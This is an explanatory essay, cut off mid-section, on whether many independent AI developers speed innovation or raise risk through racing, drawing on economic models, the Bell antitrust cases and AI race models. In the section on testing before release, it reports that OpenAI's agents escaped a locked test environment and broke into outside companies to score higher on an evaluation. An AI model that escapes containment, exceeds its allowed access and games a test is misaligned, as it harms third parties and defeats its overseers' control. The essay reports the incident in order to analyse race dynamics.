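# Whether many independent AI developers speed innovation or raise risk by racing

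## What decentralized AI development means

In decentralized AI development, many organisations build artificial intelligence, and each decides independently what to build, how fast to build it and when to release it. The alternative is development by one organisation or a few. Supporters of decentralization argue that many developers try more ideas and therefore find more good ones. Those who prefer fewer developers argue that competitors who fear losing first place will test their systems less and release them sooner, which could lead to catastrophe with a technology this powerful.

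The systems at issue are mostly large language models and agents that developers build from them. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are adjusted during training until the model predicts its training data well. The largest training runs use many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the work those chips can do is called "compute". A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. Some developers instead publish the weights, which are then called open weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model.

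### Three uses of the word

Writers on AI use "decentralized" in at least three senses. It can mean that there are many frontier developers, which are organisations that build models at or near the highest capability of the time. It can also mean that the means to build and run models (chips, data, skilled staff and downloadable weights) are widely held. Engineers also use the word for training a single model on many owners' computers, connected over the internet.

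The number of AI developers and how widely the means of development are shared can vary separately. If only two companies worked at the frontier but both published their weights, there would be few developers and very wide access. If twenty companies worked there, but all kept their models closed and rented chips from the same few suppliers, there would be many developers and narrow access.

Large companies already spread training runs over several of their own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a workshop paper on AI governance, distinguishes this from communities training a model over the internet with no central point of control. Only community training takes development out of the hands of large companies, and it is still small. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest such runs had used about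 a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models of the time. The scale of these runs had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training, so on trend they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that the trend could last that long, because volunteers and small companies would have to assemble an enormous stock of chips, and it did not expect decentralized runs to reach the frontier this decade. The dispute about innovation and racing is therefore about how many frontier developers there are and how widely the means to build and run models are spread.

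### The field in December 2026

Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, lead on most measures. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs the same tests on many developers' models, gave them the top five places on its Intelligence Index in October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon next at 50. The lead was not uniform. Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot each had the best score on one of the index's nine tests. By 3 December the highest score on a companion index, built for comparing models over time, belonged to Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

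Most of the strong open-weight models come from China. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, counted four Chinese models among the best five in August. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba among the most notable Chinese developers. Meituan, best known for food delivery, has also built a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and says it used only Chinese-made chips (Fortune, 2026). The best American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best closed models and Ergo is about six months behind.

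How many of these count as frontier developers depends on the cutoff and the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index when it appeared in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Four days later, Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests with harder ones, and the same model scored 46 while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. A strict count would include only two or three frontier developers, while a generous one that included Meta, SpaceXAI, Amazon and the leading Chinese companies would reach about a dozen.

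Money limits the number of developers more than anything else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five developers had at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip: about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, with Google's running from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in just the three months from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The same page puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Chinese developers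 still belong in any reasonable list, because a developer can be competitive in capability with far fewer resources. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) allows for this in its definition of the frontier.

The economics of AI models favour having few developers at the top. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, pointed out that a model costs a great deal to train and very little to run for one more customer. With the same training bill, a developer with ten times the customers spends a tenth as much on training per customer, which favours whoever is already large. Vipra and Korinek expected one producer or a small number at the frontier, with intense competition among the models behind it. Three years later this looks about right, with a small number of developers at the frontier rather than one.

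The means of building and running AI models have spread unevenly. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Fortune reported that at one point in mid-July the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, all came from Chinese companies. But outsiders cannot reproduce a model from its weights alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Chips are even more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that the five American developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total, which leaves a good deal for others who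 can pay for it. A fully open project can reach a respectable size only if somebody pays for the compute. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes what it calls the largest open training run in history, which uses compute donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife.

"Independent" also needs qualifying, because rival developers can rely on each other for computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, including Google, and SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google, as Epoch AI notes. They are still independent in the sense that matters for racing, since each decides for itself when a model is ready.

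### From trained model to release

The details differ between developers, but the usual path from training to release is roughly this:

1. The developer pretrains a model on a very large body of text, code and other data. The model can now continue a document, and is not yet much use as an assistant.
2. The developer trains it further, on example answers, human ratings and tasks that a program can score, so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests.
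3. Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, test the result. They measure how useful it is. They also look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, for ways around its refusals, and for misbehaviour such as deceiving the user.
4. The developer repairs what the tests turned up, through more training or through filters placed around the model, and tests again.
5. Managers decide whether to release the model, to whom and in what form.
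6. After release the developer watches for misuse and for faults that the tests missed, and corrects or withdraws the model if it has to.

Most safety testing happens after training ends and before the developer decides whether to release the model. By then the developer has paid for training but the model earns nothing, so each extra week of testing delays sales and gives rivals more time to release first. Fixing a problem can also change the model's behaviour elsewhere, so the developer has to repeat some of the tests.

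Testing takes skilled people. Someone who can judge whether a model would help an attacker break into a bank could usually be improving the model instead. Testing also takes more compute than one might think. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its index at the lowest effort setting and 58 at the highest, at about $1 and $10 a task respectively. A safety tester who used the low setting to save money would underestimate what the model can do. The chips that run the tests could otherwise serve customers or train the next model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the term "race dynamics" for the pressure to release systems before adequate safety testing.

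The list simplifies the process, and harm can occur before release. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Publishing a model's weights reduces the developer's control after release. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own servers on 23 October and could have corrected or withdrawn it for everyone until it published the weights on 4 November. After that, it could not recall the copies.

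### A choice between testing and speed

Economists have a few standard concepts for situations in which each party acts sensibly but all of them do badly. A small invented example is enough to introduce these concepts.

Suppose two developers, A and B, have finished equally good models. Each can test fully or release early. The market is worth 10 in total, so they get 5 each if they release at the same time. If only one releases early, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each early release also risks a serious accident, with an expected loss of 2 for A, 2 for B and 4 for the public. We assume the rival loses too because customers and regulators would react against AI companies in general.

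| | B tests fully | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A releases early** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

For instance, if A releases early and B tests, A gets 8 − 2 = 6 and B gets 2 − 2 = 0. If both release early, each gets 5 − 2 − 2 = 1.

If B tests fully, A does better by releasing early (6 rather than 5). If B releases early, A still does better by releasing early (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both release early and get 1 each, although both would have had 5 if they had tested fully. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when each side has a choice that is best for it whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both held back. The name comes from a story about two suspects,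 each of whom gains by testifying against the other.

The public, which is not a player in the table, loses 8 when both developers release early. That loss is an externality, a harm or benefit to others that the party causing it does not count. Each early release does total expected damage of 8, of which the developer responsible bears only 2. Externalities can also be good. When a developer publishes a discovery, rivals that build on it gain something the discoverer did not count. Much of the case for having many developers rests on such gains.

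Both developers release early because doing so wins each one 3 in extra sales and costs it 2 in expected losses of its own, whatever the rival does. If the extra sales were worth less than 2, both would test. They would also test if the law made a careless developer pay half of the public's loss, since its own expected loss would then be 4. A single company that owned both developers would test too, because it would gain nothing by moving sales from one to the other and would bear both their losses. Vipra and Korinek make a similar point about real markets when they write that concentration may lead producers to take more account of safety risks. The table leaves out what rivalry might contribute. It treats the two models as fixed, so competition cannot make them better or cheaper, and it doesn't count the benefit to users of getting a good model sooner.

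People in the industry describe their position in similar terms. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. According to Axios, signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Whether developers actually face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma is disputed.

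### Four separate claims

Arguments about decentralized development tend to run together four claims:

- Competition speeds progress.
- Competition cuts safety.
- Faster progress is good.
- Fewer developers would be safer.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. Competition might speed progress without reducing safety, if customers abandon developers whose models misbehave. It might also reduce safety while adding little speed, if rivals mostly duplicate one another's work and then rush to release it. People who agree that competition speeds progress may still disagree about whether the speed is good. Some may want new medicines sooner, while others may think governments and safety researchers need more time.

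Even if competition cuts safety, fewer developers would not necessarily be safer. That conclusion also assumes that the remaining developers would use their freedom from rivals to be careful. They might instead grow careless without rivals to be compared with, and if the whole economy relied on one model, any flaw in it would be present throughout the economy. Fewer developers could also be safer for reasons unrelated to racing. For example, a thief would have fewer places to steal a dangerous model from, however thoroughly each developer tested its models.

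## The case that many developers innovate more

Economists argued over whether competition speeds progress long before AI, in studies of aircraft, telephones and patents. Supporters of decentralized AI development rely on the same reasoning. They hold that more organisations try more approaches, and that a firm with rivals has more to gain from an invention than one without.

### Parallel attempts

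Nobody can tell beforehand which line of research will succeed. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), the RAND economist Richard Nelson asked when it makes sense to pay for several attempts at the same goal. He thought the US Air Force had the clearest reason to do so when it wanted a large technical advance, when it was very unsure which design was best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. According to RAND's summary of the paper, parallel work can be a very good strategy if the first stages remove much of the uncertainty.

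Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Five attempts all fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%. Each attempt adds less to this chance than the one before. The first adds 20 percentage points, the second 16 and the fifth about 8. If a success is worth 100 and an attempt costs 9, the best number of attempts is four. If a success is worth 200, the best number is seven.

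These figures depend heavily on the attempts being independent. If there is an even chance that all five rest on the same assumption, and so succeed or fail together, the overall chance of success falls to 44%. That is the average of 20%, when they amount to a single attempt, and 67%, when they are five separate attempts. Three fully independent attempts would do better, at 49%. Adding more of the correlated attempts can never raise the chance above 60%, because half the time they would still share a single 20% chance.

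Nelson had a single customer in mind, and a single large developer could also run five teams. The case for decentralization therefore depends on separate organisations differing more than teams in the same one do. The obvious reason to expect this is that teams under one management depend on the same few people's judgement of what is promising. But a single organisation can share results between its teams more easily. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, recommended starting with a wide variety of studies and dropping the weaker ones as results came in. Choosing well at each stage requires every project to see the others' results, and Arrow noted that competing firms do not share information so freely.

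High costs can also end parallel attempts. C. J. Hitch of RAND, in a comment printed with Arrow's paper, described how the Army Air Corps bought aircraft before the Second World War. Companies built prototypes with their own money, the Corps flew them against one another, and the winner got the production contract. By the time Hitch was writing, a new aircraft or missile could cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, and the Air Force usually chose from drawings. Companies made optimistic promises, the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic, and the winning company then no longer had a competitor.

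### Why a monopolist gains less from an invention

In his best-known argument, which concerns incentives, Arrow compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an inventor who sells it to a competitive industry. In a hypothetical example, customers buy 100 − *p* units of a product at a price of *p*, and the invention would cut the cost of making each unit from 60 to 40.

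In the competitive industry, the price is 60 and customers buy 40 units. The inventor can charge producers a royalty of 20 a unit, the whole saving, and collect 800. A monopolist would charge 80 before the invention, sell 20 units and earn 400. After the invention, it would charge 70, sell 30 units and earn 900. It would gain only 500, so it would reject a research project costing 600 that the inventor would undertake.

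The monopolist gains less partly because it sells fewer units and so saves less in total. It also gives up profits it was already earning, which economists call the replacement effect. This effect matters most for large inventions. If the cost fell to 10, the inventor and the monopolist would both earn 2,025 from the invention, but the monopolist would lose its old profit of 400 and gain only 1,625. Both have too little incentive to invent, because they gain less than the invention is worth to society. In the first example, the invention would be worth 1,000 to society if producers sold at the new cost, but the inventor would gain only 800.

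Arrow's argument is about a monopolist that others cannot challenge. He regarded a firm with a temporary lead as closer to competition if newcomers could still enter with new inventions, and Anthropic and OpenAI are in that position. The replacement effect is therefore a strong objection to having one protected developer, but a much weaker one to having three developers instead of ten.

Arrow also set aside the difficulty of stopping others from copying an invention. He accepted that a monopolist might keep more of the benefit, which would help offset its weaker incentive. His proof concerns cheaper ways to make an existing product, but *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can have the stronger incentive when the product is new. A monopolist that sells both the old product and the new one can set their prices together, while a newcomer has to compete with the old product's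 owner. In one version of the model, the monopolist has more incentive than the newcomer exactly when the new product is the better one. This is a problem for the case for competition in AI, where developers usually intend a new model to be better than the last.

### Schumpeter and the large, secure firm

The economist Joseph Schumpeter had defended large firms twenty years before Arrow wrote. According to Gilbert's survey of this literature, Schumpeter argued that large firms are a more stable base for research, and that perfect competition is not necessarily the best market structure for progress. If rivals immediately copy every invention, nobody earns enough to pay for the next one. Schumpeter expected a successful firm's monopoly to last only until newcomers displaced it with their own inventions. Arrow accepted part of this argument. Companies cannot get insurance against failed research,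 because it would weaken their incentive to succeed, but a large company with many small projects can in effect insure itself.

Bell Laboratories is perhaps the best example of research that a small company in a crowded market could hardly have paid for. It was the research arm of the Bell System, which ran almost all of America's telephone service. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) recount in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that Bell paid for basic science because nobody knew which part of it would help with telephones. By 1950 the laboratory employed 6,000 people. Its scientists invented the transistor and the solar cell and founded information theory.

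### The inverted U

If Arrow and Schumpeter are both partly right, innovation might rise with competition up to a point and then fall. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found this pattern in British industry, using data on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by the companies' US patents, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. They measured competition by profit margins, reasoning that fierce competition leaves little profit on each sale.

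Patenting was highest in industries with moderate margins. The fitted curve peaks where profits, after the cost of capital, are about 5% of sales, which is close to the median in the data. On that curve, an industry with margins of 10% would produce about a third less innovation than one at the peak, and an industry with no margin would produce over 40% less.

Successful inventions can raise margins, which would confuse cause and effect. Aghion and colleagues therefore also used changes in competition that came from government policy: privatisations under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market and rulings by the British competition authority. The curve barely changed. Its shape was also the same when they measured innovation by research spending, but they had much less spending data and the result was not statistically significant.

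Their explanation is that competition affects firms differently depending on how far apart they are. If two level firms quietly avoid competing, each earns up to half of what a clear leader would earn, so pulling ahead may only double its profit. If they compete fiercely, each earns nothing until it pulls ahead. Competition therefore gives level firms more reason to innovate, which Aghion and colleagues call the escape-competition effect. But a firm that has fallen behind can only hope to draw level, and it has less reason to try when fierce competition makes being level worth less. When competition is weak, firms are level more often, so strengthening it speeds innovation. When competition is already strong, one firm is more often ahead and the other has little reason to catch up.

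The data also supported the model's predictions that more competitive industries would have wider productivity gaps between firms, and that the curve would be steeper in industries where firms were close in productivity. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best AI models scored almost the same in October, look similarly close, so according to this theory their rivalry should strongly encourage innovation.

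The study is good evidence that rivalry between close competitors encourages innovation, but only weak evidence on whether adding developers would help. Every industry in its model has exactly two firms, and competition increases when they stop colluding, not when a third firm enters.

### The patent race

Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) varies the number of firms competing to make a discovery. Each of *n* identical firms chooses how much to spend on research, and the first to make the discovery wins a fixed prize. A firm that spends *x* has a discovery rate of *h*(*x*), its chance of success per year while no firm has yet succeeded. The rates of independent firms add up, so the average wait for a discovery is 1/(*n* × *h*(*x*)) years.

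Loury found that each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows, because it is less likely to make the discovery first. The discovery still comes sooner, because the extra firms more than make up for the lower spending of each. This holds as long as firms cut their own spending only slightly when a rival spends more.

The figures below come from an invented case. The prize is worth 800 when somebody wins it, firms discount future money at 10% a year, and entering the race costs 30. A firm that spends *x* has a yearly discovery rate of √*x*/100, so spending 100 gives a rate of 0.1, or an average wait of ten years.

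| Firms | Each spends on research | Total research spending | Average wait | Joint gain after all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10.0 years | 270 |
| 2 | 88 | 176 | 5.3 years | 286 |
| 5 | 53 | 265 | 2.7 years | 213 |
| 12 | 27 | 320 | 1.6 years | 9 |

Going from one firm to five cuts the wait by almost three quarters, though each firm spends only about half as much. But much of the extra money duplicates work. If the five firms could agree on a budget, they would do best to spend about 17.5 each, which would make the wait 4.8 years and raise their joint gain from 213 to 304. Without an agreement, each firm spends more because it considers its own improved chance of winning but ignores the equal harm to its rivals' chances.

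Too many firms also enter. The joint gain is highest with two firms, but each additional firm up to the twelfth can still expect a profit. Twelve firms together spend almost the full value of the prize trying to win it.

In Loury's model, each firm's chance of making the discovery is independent of the others'. If the firms all follow the same approach, adding more of them brings the discovery forward by less than the table shows but costs just as much. The table also includes only the discovery's value to the firms. A discovery worth far more to the public than to the firm that makes it can justify a lot of duplicated work.

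### What happened when Bell's patents became free

Models like these are hard to test, because governments rarely change the structure of an industry while leaving everything else alone. The antitrust case against the Bell System came close. The US government sued Bell in 1949, accusing it of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment, and wanted to separate it from its equipment maker, Western Electric. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs, lobbied for Bell, and the case ended in January 1956 with a settlement called a consent decree. Bell kept Western Electric but had to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

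The decree freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force. About 58% of them were mainly useful outside telecommunications, in industries where Bell sold nothing. Before the decree, Bell had charged other companies 1% to 6% of their sales for a licence.

Watzinger and colleagues measured later inventions by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others, matched by year, technical field and number of citations before 1949. The two groups were cited at the same rate until 1954. Bell's patents were cited more often starting in 1955, after Bell had proposed free licensing as a way to settle, and the difference disappeared around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

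Over those years, the decree increased other companies' citations to Bell's patents by 17%. Young, small companies and individual inventors increased theirs by 32%, and everyone else by about 6%. General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA already had agreements to share patents with Bell, so they gained nothing from the decree. Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in these three companies' citations, which makes it unlikely that Bell's fields were just becoming more popular. Bell cited its own patents somewhat less, but not enough to cancel the increase.

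Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications, where the government had hoped to help competitors. Bell's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so newcomers could use Bell's technology but had nobody to sell to. The journal version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), also finds that the decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

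Citations are an imperfect measure, partly because patent examiners add some of them. The decree also did not break up Bell Labs, so the study is evidence about access to existing inventions, not about how many large laboratories there should be. One rich monopolist made the original discoveries, and many small companies found further uses for them once the discoveries were free to use. In AI, publishing a model's weights resembles the decree more than adding another frontier developer would.

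The government broke up the Bell System in 1984, separating the local telephone companies from the rest so that they could buy equipment from anyone. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, estimate that patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19% compared with similar fields, with a margin of error from 7% to 31%. Bell's own patenting fell by 24%, though the number of its most important patents did not fall. The number of narrow technical categories with at least one new patent rose by about 9%, which suggests that the newcomers were not just repeating Bell's work. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, and the number of companies making such equipment rose by more than half.

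The two episodes together support the case for many developers better than any of the models do. They also suggest that newcomers need customers as well as technology.

### What the argument needs in AI

This argument depends on developers taking different approaches. Five companies that train similar models on similar data, and hire from the same few laboratories, may be closer to the 44% in the earlier example than to the 67%. An unusual idea from a sixth company could then help more than another large budget spent on the usual approach. How much AI developers differ has to be judged from the record of AI advances, not from theory.

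Newcomers must also be able to afford entry. The small companies that built on Bell's patents paid nothing for them and could work on a modest scale. A frontier developer now spends billions of dollars a year on compute, which puts AI closer to Hitch's missiles than to the prototypes of the 1930s. Adapting an open-weight model or testing a new method on a small one is much cheaper, so the argument for many developers is stronger for this kind of work than for the largest training runs.

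Finally, getting a discovery sooner must be worth more than the duplicated effort. In the patent-race example, suppose the discovery is worth 8,000 to society, while the winner still receives only 800. Society's gain after all costs is then about 4,980 with two firms and 6,210 with twelve, so the race with more firms is better. Many people expect AI to bring benefits, in medicine for example, that far exceed what developers can charge for. But in Loury's model, the prize is equally good no matter who wins it or how hastily they worked. If haste makes the result more dangerous, as in race models that include safety, a shorter wait could do harm.

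## The case that more competitors take more risk

Models of AI races, unlike Loury's model of a patent race, include the danger of haste. A developer can get ahead by spending less on safety, and if its system then causes a catastrophe, its rivals and the public suffer too. In most of these models, more competitors mean more danger, but the reasons differ from model to model, and some changes to the assumptions reverse the result.

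### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' safety makes no difference because they never finish.

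The value of μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, a team that abandons all precautions adds only 1 to its score, which rarely makes up for a lack of skill. If μ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any team that takes all of them.

Teams also differ from ordinary gamblers because they care who wins if they lose. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. When enmity is 0, a team does not mind losing to a rival, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Companies can have enmity in this sense without disliking each other. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, suggest that enmity may be low when the first-mover advantage, the lasting benefit of arriving before rivals, is weak.

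In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to a rival, so the team gains 0.01 × *se*/μ. Its own AI also becomes slightly more dangerous, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, so the expected loss is 0.01/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). Extra teams leave the gain unchanged but reduce the expected loss, because each team is less likely to win and suffer from its own carelessness. Doubling the number of teams therefore halves their safety, unless they were so cautious to start with that full safety is still worthwhile.

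When each team knows its own capability but not the others', the weak teams take the most risk, because they have little chance of winning otherwise. When every team knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the best two matters. The runner-up can overtake a leader with safety *s* only by cutting its own safety to below *s* minus the gap. Its AI would then probably fail, whereas giving up still gets it (1 − *e*)*s* from the leader's success. The leader can therefore stay ahead with a safety level equal to the gap divided by *e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%.

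For μ = 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 0.5 | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 0.5 | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row, and reducing enmity lowers it wherever the risk was above zero. Knowledge raises the risk because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is just behind it, has more reason to take risks.

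Extra teams can make the race safer in one case, when skill matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With more teams, the winner is more likely to be very capable, so it can take fewer risks and still win. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still concluded that merging teams would usually help.

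Bova and colleagues use the same model to study a promise by every firm to donate a large part of any enormous profits from AI. The promise narrows the difference between winning and losing, so it works like lower enmity. If all the firms pledged half of the prize, and valued the donations as highly as their own profits, enmity would fall from 1 to 0.5. In the table, that would reduce the chance of disaster from 67% to 45% for five teams that know everyone's capability.

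These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or *e* for real developers. The model also assumes that safety always slows developers down. A developer whose customers paid more for a safer product would face a different choice. Finally, the model assumes a single race with one winner and no chance to correct a mistake, and the team with the best score always wins, so even a tiny lead decides the race.

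### How much a small lead is worth

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model. Two countries race to build a dangerous military technology, and the one with the better score is more likely to win but not certain to. If its lead is *d*, it wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is and e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With a lead of 0.1, a country wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 99% when it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

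More decisive races are usually more dangerous. If sacrificing a little safety hardly changes the odds of winning, neither side has much reason to do it, and as *m* approaches 0 both choose full safety.

This changes the earlier conclusion about information. Countries that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but if they find they are close, they may start a race to the bottom, with each lowering its safety to keep up with the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when leads are very decisive. In the example they plot, with high enmity, the change comes at an *m* of about 6. Countries that don't know even their own capability are still at least as safe as countries that each know only their own.

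Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957, the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, by contrast, public information led to haste. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, which showed that the two countries were close competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose both cases to fit their theory's predictions, so the cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. The cases are also better evidence about haste than about safety.

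AI developers know a good deal about their rivals, because anyone can test a released model, and the two leaders are nearly level. In the race model, this would be the most dangerous combination if a small lead determined who would dominate the market. But a small lead matters much less if customers can easily switch when a better AI model appears a month later. The argument therefore depends more on the size of the first-mover advantage than on whether developers publish their test results.

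In another version of the model, the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, for example because both sides run risky tests during the race. Each side then benefits less from its own caution, since the other may still cause the disaster. When neither side knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both contribute equally to the risk, the formula implies 45% less safety than when only the winner's choice matters, provided that safety is less than full in both cases. This version seems closer to AI, because the break-ins by OpenAI's agents happened during a test, when OpenAI had not won anything.

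### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

A new AI company needs chips and researchers that its rivals might otherwise have used. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) centres its model on this competition for resources. Firms share a fixed pool, and each divides its part between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Putting more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

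When more firms share a fixed pool of money and talent, each spends a larger part of its resources on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. The extra danger comes entirely from how firms use the money and talent.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the race is so dangerous that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an announcement by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

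In a hypothetical race among five firms, AGI is worth 100 to the firm that gets there first, and a catastrophe costs every firm 100. The firms' haste has raised the chance of catastrophe to 60%, so even the winner's expected payoff is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20. If one firm leaves and the danger hardly changes, its expected payoff is −60. If it stays, it also has a one-in-five chance at the prize, which adds 0.4 × 100 / 5 = 8 and brings its expected payoff to −52. Staying is therefore better than leaving, although all five would have been better off if nobody had raced.

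*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which rivals deploy as fast as they can despite expecting a loss. The region grows as the catastrophic risk increases. In the example above, if a catastrophe did 200 in damage instead of 100, the payoffs from staying and leaving would each fall by 60. The winner would expect a much larger loss, but every firm would still be better off by 8 if it stayed. Fear of a shared catastrophe therefore gives a firm little reason to leave a race that will continue without it. UChicago Harris suggests this may be why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation but keep building it.

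More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also lower the risk of catastrophe if the number of firms is below the critical number, but raise it if the number is above. With few firms, AGI is still worth having, so a richer firm has reason to pay for more safety work and can do so without giving up its chance of winning. With many firms, AGI is no longer worth having on average, so a firm has less reason to spend extra money on making it safe.

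If this is right, restricting developers' access to chips could make a small industry more dangerous. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This is very different from the usual proposals, which rest on the assumption that limiting computing power makes any market safer.

The type of newcomer also matters. A public project that put safety before speed could reduce the risk in some circumstances, even though it would add a competitor. It would offer a safer route to AGI, and private firms would become more cautious in response, because a firm has less to fear from taking its time when one of its rivals is also moving slowly. The benefit depends on the project staying cautious, which a government might not allow if it believed another country was about to win.

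It is reasonable to assume a fixed pool over a year or two, while chip supply is limited. The assumption is harder to defend over a longer period because new developers can bring in new money, as the growth of Anthropic's spending since 2023 suggests.

### The price of a month's delay

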